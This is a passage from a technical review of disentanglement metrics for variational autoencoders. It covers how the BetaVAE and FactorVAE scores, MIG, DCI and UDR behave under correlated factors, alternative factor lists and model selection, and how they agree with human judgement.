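### Models trained on correlated data

Correlation between factors affects training as well as evaluation. A VAE's prior treats the latent dimensions as independent, so if each dimension controlled exactly one factor, the decoder would generate every combination of factor values, including ones missing from the training data. Träuble and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that a model with such a prior cannot both be disentangled and match the distribution of correlated data exactly. An entangled model can match it, so the training objective favours mixing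 the factors.

To test this in practice, they created versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. They sampled the values c_1 and c_2 of the pair from

p(c_1, c_2) ∝ exp(−(c_1 − αc_2)² / (2σ²))

where α adjusts for the different ranges of the two factors and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The settings σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlation coefficients of roughly 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16 for two continuous factors that range from 0 to 1. For each dataset and correlation strength, Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models: six kinds of VAE, with six regularisation strengths and five random seeds each. This part of the study comprised 2,880 models.

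They measured the mixing of each pair of factors with a pairwise entanglement score:

1. Train boosted decision trees to predict each factor from the code, and record how important each latent dimension is for each factor.
2. Draw a link between every factor and every dimension, weighted by importance.
3. Delete all links below a threshold, and find the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected through shared dimensions.

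A high value means that the two factors share important dimensions. These are the means over 180 models, with the median for the other pairs of factors at σ = 0.2 in the last column:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and x-position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
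| MPI3D: the robot arm's two joint movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and orientation | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |

Stronger correlation led to more mixing on every dataset, though the effect was much larger on Shapes3D than on the other two. Latent traversals showed mixing even in the model that scored best on Eastwood and Williams' disentanglement measure among those trained on Shapes3D with the strongest correlation between size and orientation. Two of its dimensions each changed both factors, one following the correlation and the other running across it.

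The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did not detect this. Träuble and colleagues computed both scores on images from the correlated distribution and again on images with independent factors, and found no clear trend in either case as the correlation grew stronger. This is partly because both scores average over all factors. On Shapes3D, a classifier that completely confused two factors but recognised the other four would still score 83%.

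Träuble and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with only the two correlated factors. Eastwood and Williams' measure then tracked the mixing, but the other measures still showed weak trends or none, so averaging is not the whole explanation. They consider this partly expected, because a code made of the correlated factors themselves would get a perfect result on both scores, and a linear transformation of those factors would get a perfect BetaVAE score. The rotated codes in the previous section suggest that the FactorVAE score is little better at detecting such a transformation.

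Evaluating on images with independently sampled factors therefore removes the distortions in the toy examples above, but it does not make either score sensitive to what the model learned from correlated data. It also requires images of factor combinations that were rare or absent in training, so a simulator or a complete grid is again necessary.

### Dependence on the list of factors

Several lists of factors can often describe the same images equally well. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of rectangles, which can be described by width and length or by width and diagonal. A code that stores width and diagonal is perfectly modular relative to the second list, but it would fail a strict test of modularity built on width and length, because the diagonal depends on both sides.

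The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are less strict. Suppose the width and length vary independently, and one latent dimension encodes the width while another encodes the diagonal. Fixing the width removes all variance from the width dimension, and fixing the length reduces the variance of the diagonal dimension only. The dimension whose variance falls the most is therefore different for each factor, so both scores are 100%.

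Other lists do change the result. A rectangle is also determined by its area and the ratio of its sides, and

log area = log width + log length, log ratio = log width − log length

If log width and log length are independent and follow the same normal distribution, log area and log ratio are independent too. An encoder that stores log area and log ratio scores 100% when the evaluator lists area and ratio as the factors. The same encoder scores 50% on the same images, which is chance level, if the evaluator lists width and length instead, because each stored number depends equally on both.

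Duan and colleagues use colour to argue that researchers do not choose the "canonical" list of factors on any principled basis. People tend to think of colour in terms of hue and saturation, but amounts of red, green and blue describe the same colours. A measure that treats one of these lists as correct penalises a model for learning the other, even if both are equally useful for recombining properties.

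Leaving a factor off the list has a large effect too, as Fil and colleagues' dSprites scores with and without shape showed. An omitted factor does not disappear from the images, however, and a listed factor can share a dimension with it unnoticed. Let u be an unlisted factor, and let

z_1 = 0.6v_1 + 0.8u

Suppose that each of the other three listed factors has a clean dimension. Fixing v_1 leaves 64% of the variance of z_1 and all of the variance elsewhere, so the FactorVAE score is 100%. If the evaluator adds u to the list, z_1 has the lowest normalised variance whether v_1 or u is fixed, and the score drops to 80%. 3D Cars, a dataset that Duan and colleagues used, has labels for car model and rotation but not for colour, so a perfect score based on those labels would not rule out a dimension that changes rotation and colour together.

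Locatello and colleagues included such unlisted variation in three variants of dSprites. One gives the shapes random colours, one adds a noisy background, and the third places the shapes on random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. On the third variant, the models failed to reconstruct the shape. Unlisted variation can therefore affect whether a model learns the listed factors at all, as well as how it arranges them.

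### Labels that the image cannot reveal

Even a listed factor may not be fully visible in an image. Shi points out that a square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn. dSprites labels all three shapes with orientations from 0° to 360°, so images with different orientation labels can be identical.

Suppose a code for dSprites stores x-position, y-position, scale and shape cleanly, and z_5 stores the smallest rotation that produces the image. At an orientation label of 200°, z_5 is 20° for a square or an ellipse and 200° for a heart, so fixing the label doesn't fix z_5. For labels of 270° and above, which make up a quarter of the range, the variance of z_5 across the three shapes is 1.6 times its variance over the whole dataset, so another dimension gets the vote. The FactorVAE score is then about 95% in large batches, although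 the code contains everything the images show.

An evaluator could avoid the ambiguity by testing only on hearts, but would then have to take shape off the list.

### Choosing among models trained without labels

VAEs are attractive because they can be trained without labels, so it is awkward to select the best model with a score that needs many labels. Higgins and colleagues proposed tuning β by searching on weakly labelled data or, when no labels exist, by looking at the model's outputs.

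Locatello and colleagues doubt that this dependence on labels can be avoided. They prove that, for any prior with two or more independent dimensions, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution of codes unchanged but make every new dimension depend on every old one. With a suitable decoder, the transformed codes generate exactly the same distribution of images as the original codes. One therefore cannot tell from the images alone which code is disentangled without further assumptions about the model and the data.

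"A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation" reports, from experiments with more than 14,000 models, that good models seemingly cannot be identified without labels, even with settings that worked well on other datasets. Tuning β does not solve the problem, because the random seed matters so much that choosing among models trained with the same β would also require labels.

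Anyone who has labels could use them to improve the model instead of only ranking it. Träuble and colleagues took their models trained on Shapes3D with the strongest correlation between size and orientation, fitted a linear regression to predict the two factors, and replaced the two entangled dimensions with its predictions. The mean pairwise entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000.

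Kim and Mnih give a different justification for scores that need labels. They agree that unsupervised training is most useful where the factors are unknown, and call for a reliable measure that doesn't need labels. Researchers could then check such a measure against a supervised score. On this view, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores only need to work on synthetic datasets, provided that an unsupervised measure that agrees with them there also works on other datasets.

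### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Duan and colleagues attempted to build such a measure, the Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). It is based on the idea that disentangled codes for the same data resemble one another, whereas entangled codes differ from model to model. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues shows that this would not follow from the prior alone. Duan and colleagues rely instead on earlier theoretical work on how VAEs are built in practice. According to that work, training pushes the decoder to separate factors by how much they change the image, much as PCA does, so different runs should arrive at the same dimensions, except for their order and sign.

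The method works as follows:

1. Train several models with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. For two of these models, calculate the similarity R(a, b) between every dimension a of one and every dimension b of the other. The similarity is either the absolute value of a rank correlation or the size of a weight in a regression that predicts one model's dimensions from the other's.
3. For each informative dimension, find its strongest similarity r to any dimension of the other model, and divide r² by the sum of all its similarities.
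4. Average these values over the informative dimensions of both models.
5. Repeat the comparison with other models, and take the median as the model's UDR score.

For instance, a dimension with similarities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gets 0.81, while one with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.25. A high score thus requires a clear one-to-one match between the dimensions of different models. No step uses labels, interventions or a list of factors.

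On dSprites and Shapes3D, Duan and colleagues compared UDR's rankings with those of four supervised measures: the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and Eastwood and Williams' disentanglement measure. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. This was almost as high as the supervised measures' average correlation with one another, 0.67. For β-VAEs on dSprites, UDR's correlation with the BetaVAE score alone rose from 0.51 with five comparisons per model to 0.61 with 45.

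These correlations are moderate, and when the rankings differ, it is not obvious which one is wrong. For example, a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDR scores (0.444 and 0.607). Duan and colleagues judged from latent traversals that the β-VAE was clearly less entangled, and concluded that the supervised score was too lenient. If researchers can overrule the FactorVAE score by eye, it is a questionable standard for calibrating UDR. Still, Duan and colleagues recommend using the supervised scores much as Kim and Mnih intended. Before applying UDR to a new kind of model, they say, researchers should check on well-studied datasets that its rankings agree with the supervised ones.

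UDR also replaces the assumptions about factors with assumptions about models. It cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because the good one would have nothing to match. It does not penalise a model for leaving out factors, and models that leave some out often score higher than those that capture them all. Agreement between models also does not guarantee that they are right. Träuble and colleagues found that models trained on strongly correlated factors typically used one dimension for variation along the correlation and another for variation across it. If different runs consistently learn these two directions, UDR could give them a high score even though both dimensions mix the factors.

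## Do the two scores agree with each other and with other metrics?

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores tend to rank models in a similar order. They agree less with some other metrics, and the agreement varies by dataset.

Kim and Mnih compared the two scores on dSprites when they introduced the FactorVAE score. They found correlations of 0.404 (Pearson), 0.444 (Spearman) and 0.310 (Kendall), which they call fairly high.

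The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Its square is 0.16, so a linear relation with one score accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. The Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.310 means the scores put about 66% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. "Fairly high" therefore seems generous, given that the two scores have the same purpose and almost the same sampling plan.

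### The main alternatives

Several other metrics start from a table of how strongly each factor is related to each latent dimension. They differ in how they compute the table and how they reduce it to one number.

The mutual information gap (MIG) uses the mutual information I(v_k; z_j). For each factor, let z_a be the dimension with the most information about it and z_b the runner-up. Then

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(v_k; z_a) − I(v_k; z_b)] / H(v_k)

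where H(v_k) is the factor's entropy. The result is 1 if a single dimension determines each factor and no other dimension contains any information about it.

The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, which Kumar and colleagues proposed, has the same structure but measures prediction instead of information. S_kj is the accuracy with which dimension j alone predicts factor k, such as the R² of a linear regression:

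SAP = (1/K) Σ_k (S_ka − S_kb)

DCI Disentanglement is the modularity measure of Eastwood and Williams, and the initials stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. As explained earlier, it uses the shares P_i1 to P_iK of dimension i's importance that belong to each factor. The overall score is a weighted average,

DCI Disentanglement = Σ_i ρ_i (1 − H(P_i))

where ρ_i is dimension i's share of all the importance in the table, so dimensions that hardly help to predict anything count for little.

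MIG and SAP compare dimensions for each factor, so they measure compactness. DCI Disentanglement compares factors for each dimension, so it measures modularity. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score also compares factors for each dimension, but it uses mutual information. For one dimension with its highest mutual information at factor m, the score is

1 − Σ_(k≠m) I(v_k; z_j)² / ((K − 1) · I(v_m; z_j)²)

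To compute the interventional robustness score (IRS), which doesn't use such a table, the evaluator fixes the factor v_k that a dimension should encode and finds the dimension's average value. The evaluator then changes the other factors and records the furthest that the dimension moves from this average. The evaluator averages this distance over the values of v_k, divides it by the furthest that the dimension can move when no factor is fixed, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, let z_1 = 0.8v_1 + 0.6v_2, with both factors between −1 and 1. Then z_1 can move up to 0.6 from its average with v_1 fixed and up to 1.4 with nothing fixed, so the IRS is 1 − 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.57.

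The rotated code from the toy examples, in which two dimensions mix two normally distributed factors, shows why these metrics can disagree with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. In the table, the MIG column gives the gap before division by the entropy, in natural units, and the DCI column assumes that importance is proportional to the variance explained:

| Rotation θ | BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores | MIG gap, ln(cot θ) | SAP, cos 2θ | DCI Disentanglement |
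|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 100% | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 30° | 100% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 44° | 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 45° | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three alternatives fall steadily as the mixing increases, while the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores stay at their maximum until the mixing is exactly equal. The alternatives could therefore clearly rank models that all mix their factors to some degree, even when those models tie on the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores.

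### Fixing one factor or changing one factor

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores both fix one factor and let the others vary. The dimension that encodes the fixed factor should then stay constant, a property called consistency. Other metrics change one factor and keep the rest fixed. Only the dimension that encodes the changed factor should then move, a property called restrictiveness. Locatello and colleagues place IRS among these metrics. The 2016 forerunner of the BetaVAE score also changed one factor and kept the rest fixed.

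The change-one variant of the FactorVAE score, described earlier, comes from *Relevance Factor VAE* and uses the dimension with the highest variance. Carbonneau and colleagues call it Z-max Variance.

The two tests are equivalent when each dimension is a weighted sum of independent factors. If factor k accounts for a share s of a dimension's variance, fixing factor k leaves a share 1 − s, and changing only factor k produces a share s. The dimension with the lowest variance in the first test therefore has the highest variance in the second, so both tests record the same dimension.

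The results can differ when factors interact. Let v_1 and v_2 each be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let

z_1 = v_1 · v_2, z_2 = v_1, z_3 = v_2

Suppose z_1 depends on both factors, z_2 only on v_1, and z_3 only on v_2. If v_1 is fixed, z_2 is constant while z_1 and z_3 still vary fully. If v_2 is fixed, z_3 is constant instead. The FactorVAE score is therefore 100%, despite the fault in z_1. For the change-one score, only one factor changes at a time. If it is v_1, z_1 and z_2 vary equally, and if it is v_2, z_1 and z_3 do. With ties broken at random, half of all votes go to z_1, where the classifier is right only half the time. It is always right on the other votes, so the change-one score is 75% and detects the fault that the original score misses.

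Changing one factor also requires much denser data. Even in dSprites, for any setting of the other factors, only 32 images differ in x-position alone and only 3 differ in shape alone. A random sample contains even fewer such images. In Carbonneau and colleagues' artificial data, the seven fixed factors had 10 million possible combinations, but there were only 20,000 samples.

### The case for MIG

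*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* presents MIG as a principled measure that needs no classifier. In Locatello and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are neither general nor unbiased, because they depend on hyperparameters such as the batch size. MIG doesn't need batches of images with a fixed factor. Mutual information can also detect both linear and nonlinear relations between a factor and a dimension. Another advantage is that MIG reflects how much the factors are mixed in the rotated code.

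The argument has two weaknesses. MIG doesn't penalise a dimension for encoding several factors, and it has a hyperparameter of its own. The following code illustrates both. Let v_1 and v_2 be independent digits from 0 to 9, and let a single dimension store them as a two-digit number:

z_1 = 10v_1 + v_2

z_1 determines both factors, and no other dimension contains any information. MIG is therefore 1, although the code isn't modular at all. DCI Disentanglement is 0 because z_1 is equally important for both factors. The FactorVAE score is 50%, the chance level, while the BetaVAE score is 100%.

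These values assume that the evaluator distinguishes all 100 values of z_1. Locatello and colleagues instead divide each dimension into 20 bins to estimate mutual information. Each bin would contain five consecutive values of z_1, so an evaluator who knew the bin could identify v_1 but could tell only whether v_2 is below 5. MIG would fall from 1 to 0.65, although the code hasn't changed. Carbonneau and colleagues confirm that the estimate depends on the size of the bins. MIG therefore avoids some of the choices behind the two older scores, but the evaluator still has to choose a bin size.

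### A comparison across 14,000 models

The largest of these comparisons is the study by Locatello and colleagues, who trained six kinds of VAE:

- β-VAE
- AnnealedVAE, which gradually increases the amount of information that the code can hold
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise the code's total correlation but estimate it in different ways
- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, which push the covariance matrix of the latent dimensions towards the identity matrix, using mean representations in the first version and sampled codes in the second

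Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds per setting, which makes 1,800 models for each dataset and 14,400 for all eight. All models had the same convolutional architecture, optimiser, batch size and number of latent dimensions (ten), so differences in network design couldn't affect the comparison. The researchers fixed the settings in advance. They estimate that repeating the experiments would take almost three years on a single GPU.

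Five of the datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (images of cars), SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and MPI3D (images of a robot arm). The other three were the dSprites variants with random colours, noisy backgrounds and patches of *The Scream*. Locatello and colleagues computed seven metrics for every model: the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, MIG, SAP, DCI Disentanglement, the modularity score and IRS.

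Their rank correlations show the following pattern:

| Metrics | dSprites, Color-dSprites, Scream-dSprites | Noisy-dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB, MPI3D |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score, FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP, DCI Disentanglement | Strong correlations | Mild correlations |
| IRS with the others | Partly an exception to the strong correlations | Not very correlated |
| Modularity score with the others | An exception to the strong correlations | No consistent agreement |

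The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially closely with each other, as did MIG and DCI Disentanglement. The first agreement is unsurprising because both scores fix one factor and use a classifier to identify it. The second is more surprising because MIG measures compactness, while DCI Disentanglement measures modularity.

Locatello and colleagues explain this partly by the models in the study. Metrics of compactness and modularity agree when each factor has its own dimension, because the code is then both compact and modular, and when many factors are spread over many dimensions, because it is then neither. The trained models produced these two patterns more often than codes that spread one factor over several dimensions without mixing in others. A strong correlation among these models therefore doesn't mean that two metrics measure the same property.

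The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores fix one factor, whereas IRS changes one. The two approaches should give equivalent results when factors are independent, but IRS didn't correlate strongly with the two scores. It also had little in common with the other metrics, so the way it is calculated may be responsible. For instance, IRS depends on the largest movement of a dimension, while the two scores use averages or variances.

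The modularity score may disagree because it divides by the dimension's highest mutual information, so a dimension that contains very little information about a factor can score as well as one that encodes a factor precisely. Carbonneau and colleagues blame this division for the unduly high values they observed on artificial codes.

### Why did the two scores agree more closely than before?

Locatello and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two scores on dSprites, which suggests closer agreement than the Spearman correlation of 0.444 reported by Kim and Mnih. Neither study tested the reason for this difference, but differences in the models and in the implementations could both contribute.

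Correlations are usually higher across a wider range of models. Locatello and colleagues included six training methods and chose a wide range of regularisation strengths, while Kim and Mnih's experiments on dSprites focused on β-VAE and FactorVAE models. Suppose two scores are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.8 in a varied collection of models. In a collection where one of the scores varies only 40% as much, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would be 0.47. A difference in range could therefore explain the whole gap, although Kim and Mnih's models may not have been that similar to each other.

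Kim and Mnih stopped training the BetaVAE score's classifier while its accuracy was still rising. This would have distorted the ranking of models if some models' classifiers were closer to convergence than others. The standard logistic regression that Locatello and colleagues used should be less prone to this problem.

### When the metrics disagree about the same model

Metrics that correlate across thousands of models can still disagree strongly about individual ones. Locatello and colleagues compared a FactorVAE model and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on Shapes3D, that looked similarly disentangled in latent traversals. The FactorVAE model had twice the MIG of the DIP-VAE-I (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI Disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94). They thought the DIP-VAE-I might be the better model, since a dimension of the FactorVAE model didn't keep the shape perfectly constant.

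Some of this disagreement comes from how the tables behind the metrics are filled in rather than from the properties the metrics are meant to measure. Locatello and colleagues filled in the table for the same models in three ways: with mutual information, with importances from boosted decision trees and with the accuracy of support vector machines. They then applied each metric's final calculation to all three tables. On the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI Completeness agreed strongly, as expected because all three measure compactness, and they agreed less with DCI Disentanglement. The same calculation often ranked the models differently when it was applied to a different table.

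The tables could even indicate different faults in the same model. In a model trained on Shapes3D, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled factors when measured with decision trees, but orientation and wall colour did when measured with mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI calculation with decision trees or mutual information, ideally both.

A dataset with few factors can produce a much larger gap. In a doctoral thesis on symmetry-based disentanglement, Tonnaer used disentanglement_lib to evaluate models trained on images of a square that differ only in horizontal and vertical position. These are some of the mean scores over ten runs:

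| Model | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score | SAP | DCI Disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.945 | 0.835 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| β-VAE | 0.980 | 0.913 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| CC-VAE | 0.508 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

The β-VAE gets nearly perfect BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores but very low MIG, SAP and DCI Disentanglement scores. The DCI value of 0.017 suggests that almost every dimension responds to both positions. The low MIG and SAP values could also mean that each position occupies two dimensions, but this wouldn't lower DCI Disentanglement. With only two factors, a code that mixes them can easily score high on the two older metrics, as the rotated code showed.

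The CC-VAE's FactorVAE score is exactly 0, although guessing would give about 0.5 here. The implementation probably removed every dimension as collapsed and returned 0 because no votes were possible. The two scores can therefore differ by half their range for a code with no usable information, purely because of a software convention.

Two metrics can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. *MichiGAN*, which applies disentangled representations to single-cell data, compares PCA, a plain VAE and a β-TCVAE. Their FactorVAE scores were 0.36, 0.44 and 0.33, which puts the plain VAE first and the β-TCVAE last. Their MIG values were 0.56, 0.39 and 0.72, which reverses that order.

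### What disagreement costs

The choice of metric matters most when researchers use the metric to select a model. Carbonneau and colleagues simulated model selection by training 36 β-VAEs on Cars3D and 36 on SmallNORB, covering every combination of six values of β (0.001 to 100) and six code sizes (2 to 64 dimensions) on each dataset. They ranked the models with each metric and compared the rankings using Kendall correlations. Many correlations were weak and some were negative, even between metrics designed to measure the same property, so two people tuning the same model with different metrics could have chosen different settings.

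All metrics were computed on the same trained models, so differences between random seeds can't explain the disagreement. Differences in code size might explain some of it, because they affect the FactorVAE score as described earlier.

Locatello and colleagues tested how well the training settings predicted each metric's scores. On average across metrics and datasets, the training method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed and noise in the metrics, so a model trained with a poor regularisation strength could score higher than one trained with a good strength.

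The seed also affects the models' codes. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, measured how similar the codes of the 1,800 dSprites models from this study were, ignoring rotations. They could often identify a model's random seed from the models with the most similar codes. They also predicted many disentanglement scores better when they used the covariances of the encoder's distributions as well as the means, although the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores use only the means.

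Next, Locatello and colleagues tested whether good settings carry over from one metric or dataset to another. Each trial had three steps:

1. Draw a random seed, a metric and a dataset, and find the training method and regularisation strength with the highest score.
2. Train with these settings from a different seed, and choose a random model for comparison.
3. Compare the two models using either the same metric or another one, on either the same dataset or another one.

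The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random choice:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Changing the metric lowered the success rate by 19.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 22.3 points from changing the dataset. When both changed, the chosen settings were barely better than a coin toss. This is a serious problem for anyone who tunes a model on dSprites with one metric and hopes it will be disentangled in some other sense on new images.

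These figures are averages over all seven metrics, including the modularity score and IRS, which often disagreed with the rest. The drop from switching between the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores would probably be smaller than 19.8 points, since their rankings are among the most similar. Good settings did transfer between dSprites and its coloured variant, which the dataset averages don't show.

### Recent tests of metrics

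Later, more systematic tests of disentanglement metrics don't always include the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), for example, leaves both out. It tests DCI Disentanglement, MIG and several metrics common in research on identifiability, the question of when a model is guaranteed to recover the true factors. Two of these are the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor with one dimension of the code and averages their correlations, and R², the share of the factors' variance that a regression can predict from the whole code.

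Like Carbonneau and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues calculated codes directly from factor values, so that every failure would be due to the metric and not to training. They examined four situations:

- **Correlated factors.** A metric should depend on the encoder and not on correlations between the factors. MCC rose to as much as 0.97 for codes that mixed strongly correlated factors, while DCI Disentanglement fell close to zero.
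- **Missing factors.** A code should lose points for leaving out a factor, unless the other factors already determine it. MCC stayed at 1 even when the code kept only one of ten independent factors.
- **Extra dimensions.** Adding dimensions without changing how well the code separates the factors should not change the result. For linearly mixed codes, DCI Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten.
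- **Pure noise.** A code unrelated to the factors should score close to zero. MCC gave such a code 0.83 when there were only two samples per dimension.

No metric passed all four tests. R² did best, but it measures whether the factors can be recovered from the code as a whole, so it can't distinguish a disentangled code from a rotated one.

The toy codes in earlier sections suggest that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores would fail the tests with correlated factors and extra dimensions, and that the BetaVAE score would also fail the test with missing factors. Both scores should pass the noise test once they are rescaled for chance, provided the evaluator tests the classifier on new data points.

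DCI Disentanglement is therefore not a neutral standard for judging the two scores. If it disagrees with the FactorVAE score on correlated factors or on a code with many spare dimensions, either metric could be wrong. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting each metric's score for a random or constant code of the same size alongside the real result. Such a comparison would also have helped in the experiment where an untrained encoder with 1,000 dimensions outscored a trained VAE.

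Some recent papers still report the two scores. *L-VAE* and Shi's 2026 paper use both, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* uses the FactorVAE score. Other metrics are more common in neighbouring fields. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, published at major machine-learning venues between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 used MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG. Joshi and colleagues gave no count for the BetaVAE or FactorVAE score, and they didn't search specifically for work on VAEs, where both scores originated.

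## Does a high score mean that the representation is interpretable or useful?

Papers have used high disentanglement scores to support three claims about a code: that people can understand its dimensions, that later tasks are easier to learn from it, and that the model has found the true factors behind the images. None of these claims implies the others. For instance, a code can help a classifier without making sense to a person, and people may find a code easy to use even if it leaves out half of the factors.

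### The argument from a simple classifier

Higgins and colleagues argue for interpretability with the example of a simulator that draws apples of various colours and sizes. If a code stores shape, colour and size in separate dimensions, a linear classifier that recognises shape will still work when colour and size change. They take this robustness as a sign that the code is interpretable, which is why the BetaVAE score uses a linear classifier.

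However, the shape classifier in the example predicts the value of a factor from the code of one image, while the score's classifier receives average differences between codes and predicts which factor the paired images share. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) likewise notes that both scores test whether a classifier can predict the index of the fixed factor, not the factor's exact value.

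A code can score 100% on both metrics even if it has lost the sign of every factor. Suppose each factor v_k is standard normal and z_k = |v_k|. Two images that share v_k also share z_k, while the other dimensions differ, so both metrics can identify the shared factor. But if v_1 is the signed horizontal distance from the centre, nobody can tell from the code whether the object is on the left or the right.

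In the original experiment, the β-VAE had a BetaVAE score of 99.23%, but a linear classifier using its representation identified the x-position in only about half of the images. Although some of the errors were probably near misses, a reader who saw only the score would expect the representation to be much easier to interpret.

The argument also assumes that a code that is simple for a linear classifier is simple for a person. A linear classifier can weigh ten dimensions at once, but few people could do the same with a row of ten numbers. Finding out whether people understand high-scoring codes therefore requires experiments.

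### Comparisons with visual inspection

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, compared metrics with their own impressions of latent traversals. They trained six kinds of VAE with 20 latent dimensions on MPI3D-toy, the simulated robot-arm images. To combine five metrics, they divided each by its highest value and added up the results:

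| Training method | FactorVAE score | DCI Disentanglement | MIG | Sum of five metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.458 | 0.392 | 0.203 | 4.706 |
| FactorVAE | 0.449 | 0.389 | 0.203 | 4.611 |
| β-VAE | 0.501 | 0.373 | 0.212 | 4.599 |
| InfoVAE | 0.523 | 0.381 | 0.210 | 4.591 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.587 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 4.351 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.584 | 0.359 | 0.163 | 4.023 |

The traversals suggested that none of the models had learned a truly disentangled code. DIP-VAE-II had the lowest total score, but its traversals looked promising and it used about twice as many dimensions as the others. Abdi and colleagues concluded that all five metrics were inadequate. Sepliarskaia and colleagues cite the study as evidence that metrics are inconsistent with visual judgements.

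That criticism applies least to the FactorVAE score. It ranked DIP-VAE-II second, almost level with the top model, while the other four metrics all ranked it last, possibly because the FactorVAE score's majority-vote classifier can assign each dimension to only one factor. MPI3D-toy has seven factors, so a model with only three or four active dimensions cannot score high, which gives models that use more dimensions an advantage.

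The study is weak evidence either way. The table has one result per method, the only judges were the researchers, and they acknowledge that they did not search the training settings thoroughly. They also did not compute the BetaVAE score.

### Can people use the dimensions?

A better test is to have other people perform a task with the code. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed participants a starting image and a target image, and gave them one slider for each latent dimension. Participants moved the sliders until the decoded image matched the target closely enough. If they understood what each slider did, they should have been able to do this quickly and with few wrong moves.

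Ross and colleagues used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line and a sine wave. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a generator controlled directly by the true factors, all with five dimensions. For each dataset, 15 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, attempted five reconstructions with each model. They could skip a question after 30 seconds of unsuccessful effort. These are the mean results:

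| Dataset and model | DCI Disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites: VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines: autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines: VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

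People solved more questions with the more disentangled models. The difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the true factors remained significant after correction for the study's 435 statistical tests, but the VAE's differences from the other two were only marginally significant.

Ross and colleagues did not compute the BetaVAE or FactorVAE score. But a code that consists of the true factor values gets 100% on both, so the rows for the true factors show how well people do when the code has a perfect score. On dSprites, people still failed to solve a quarter of the questions and rated the task slightly above the middle of the difficulty scale.

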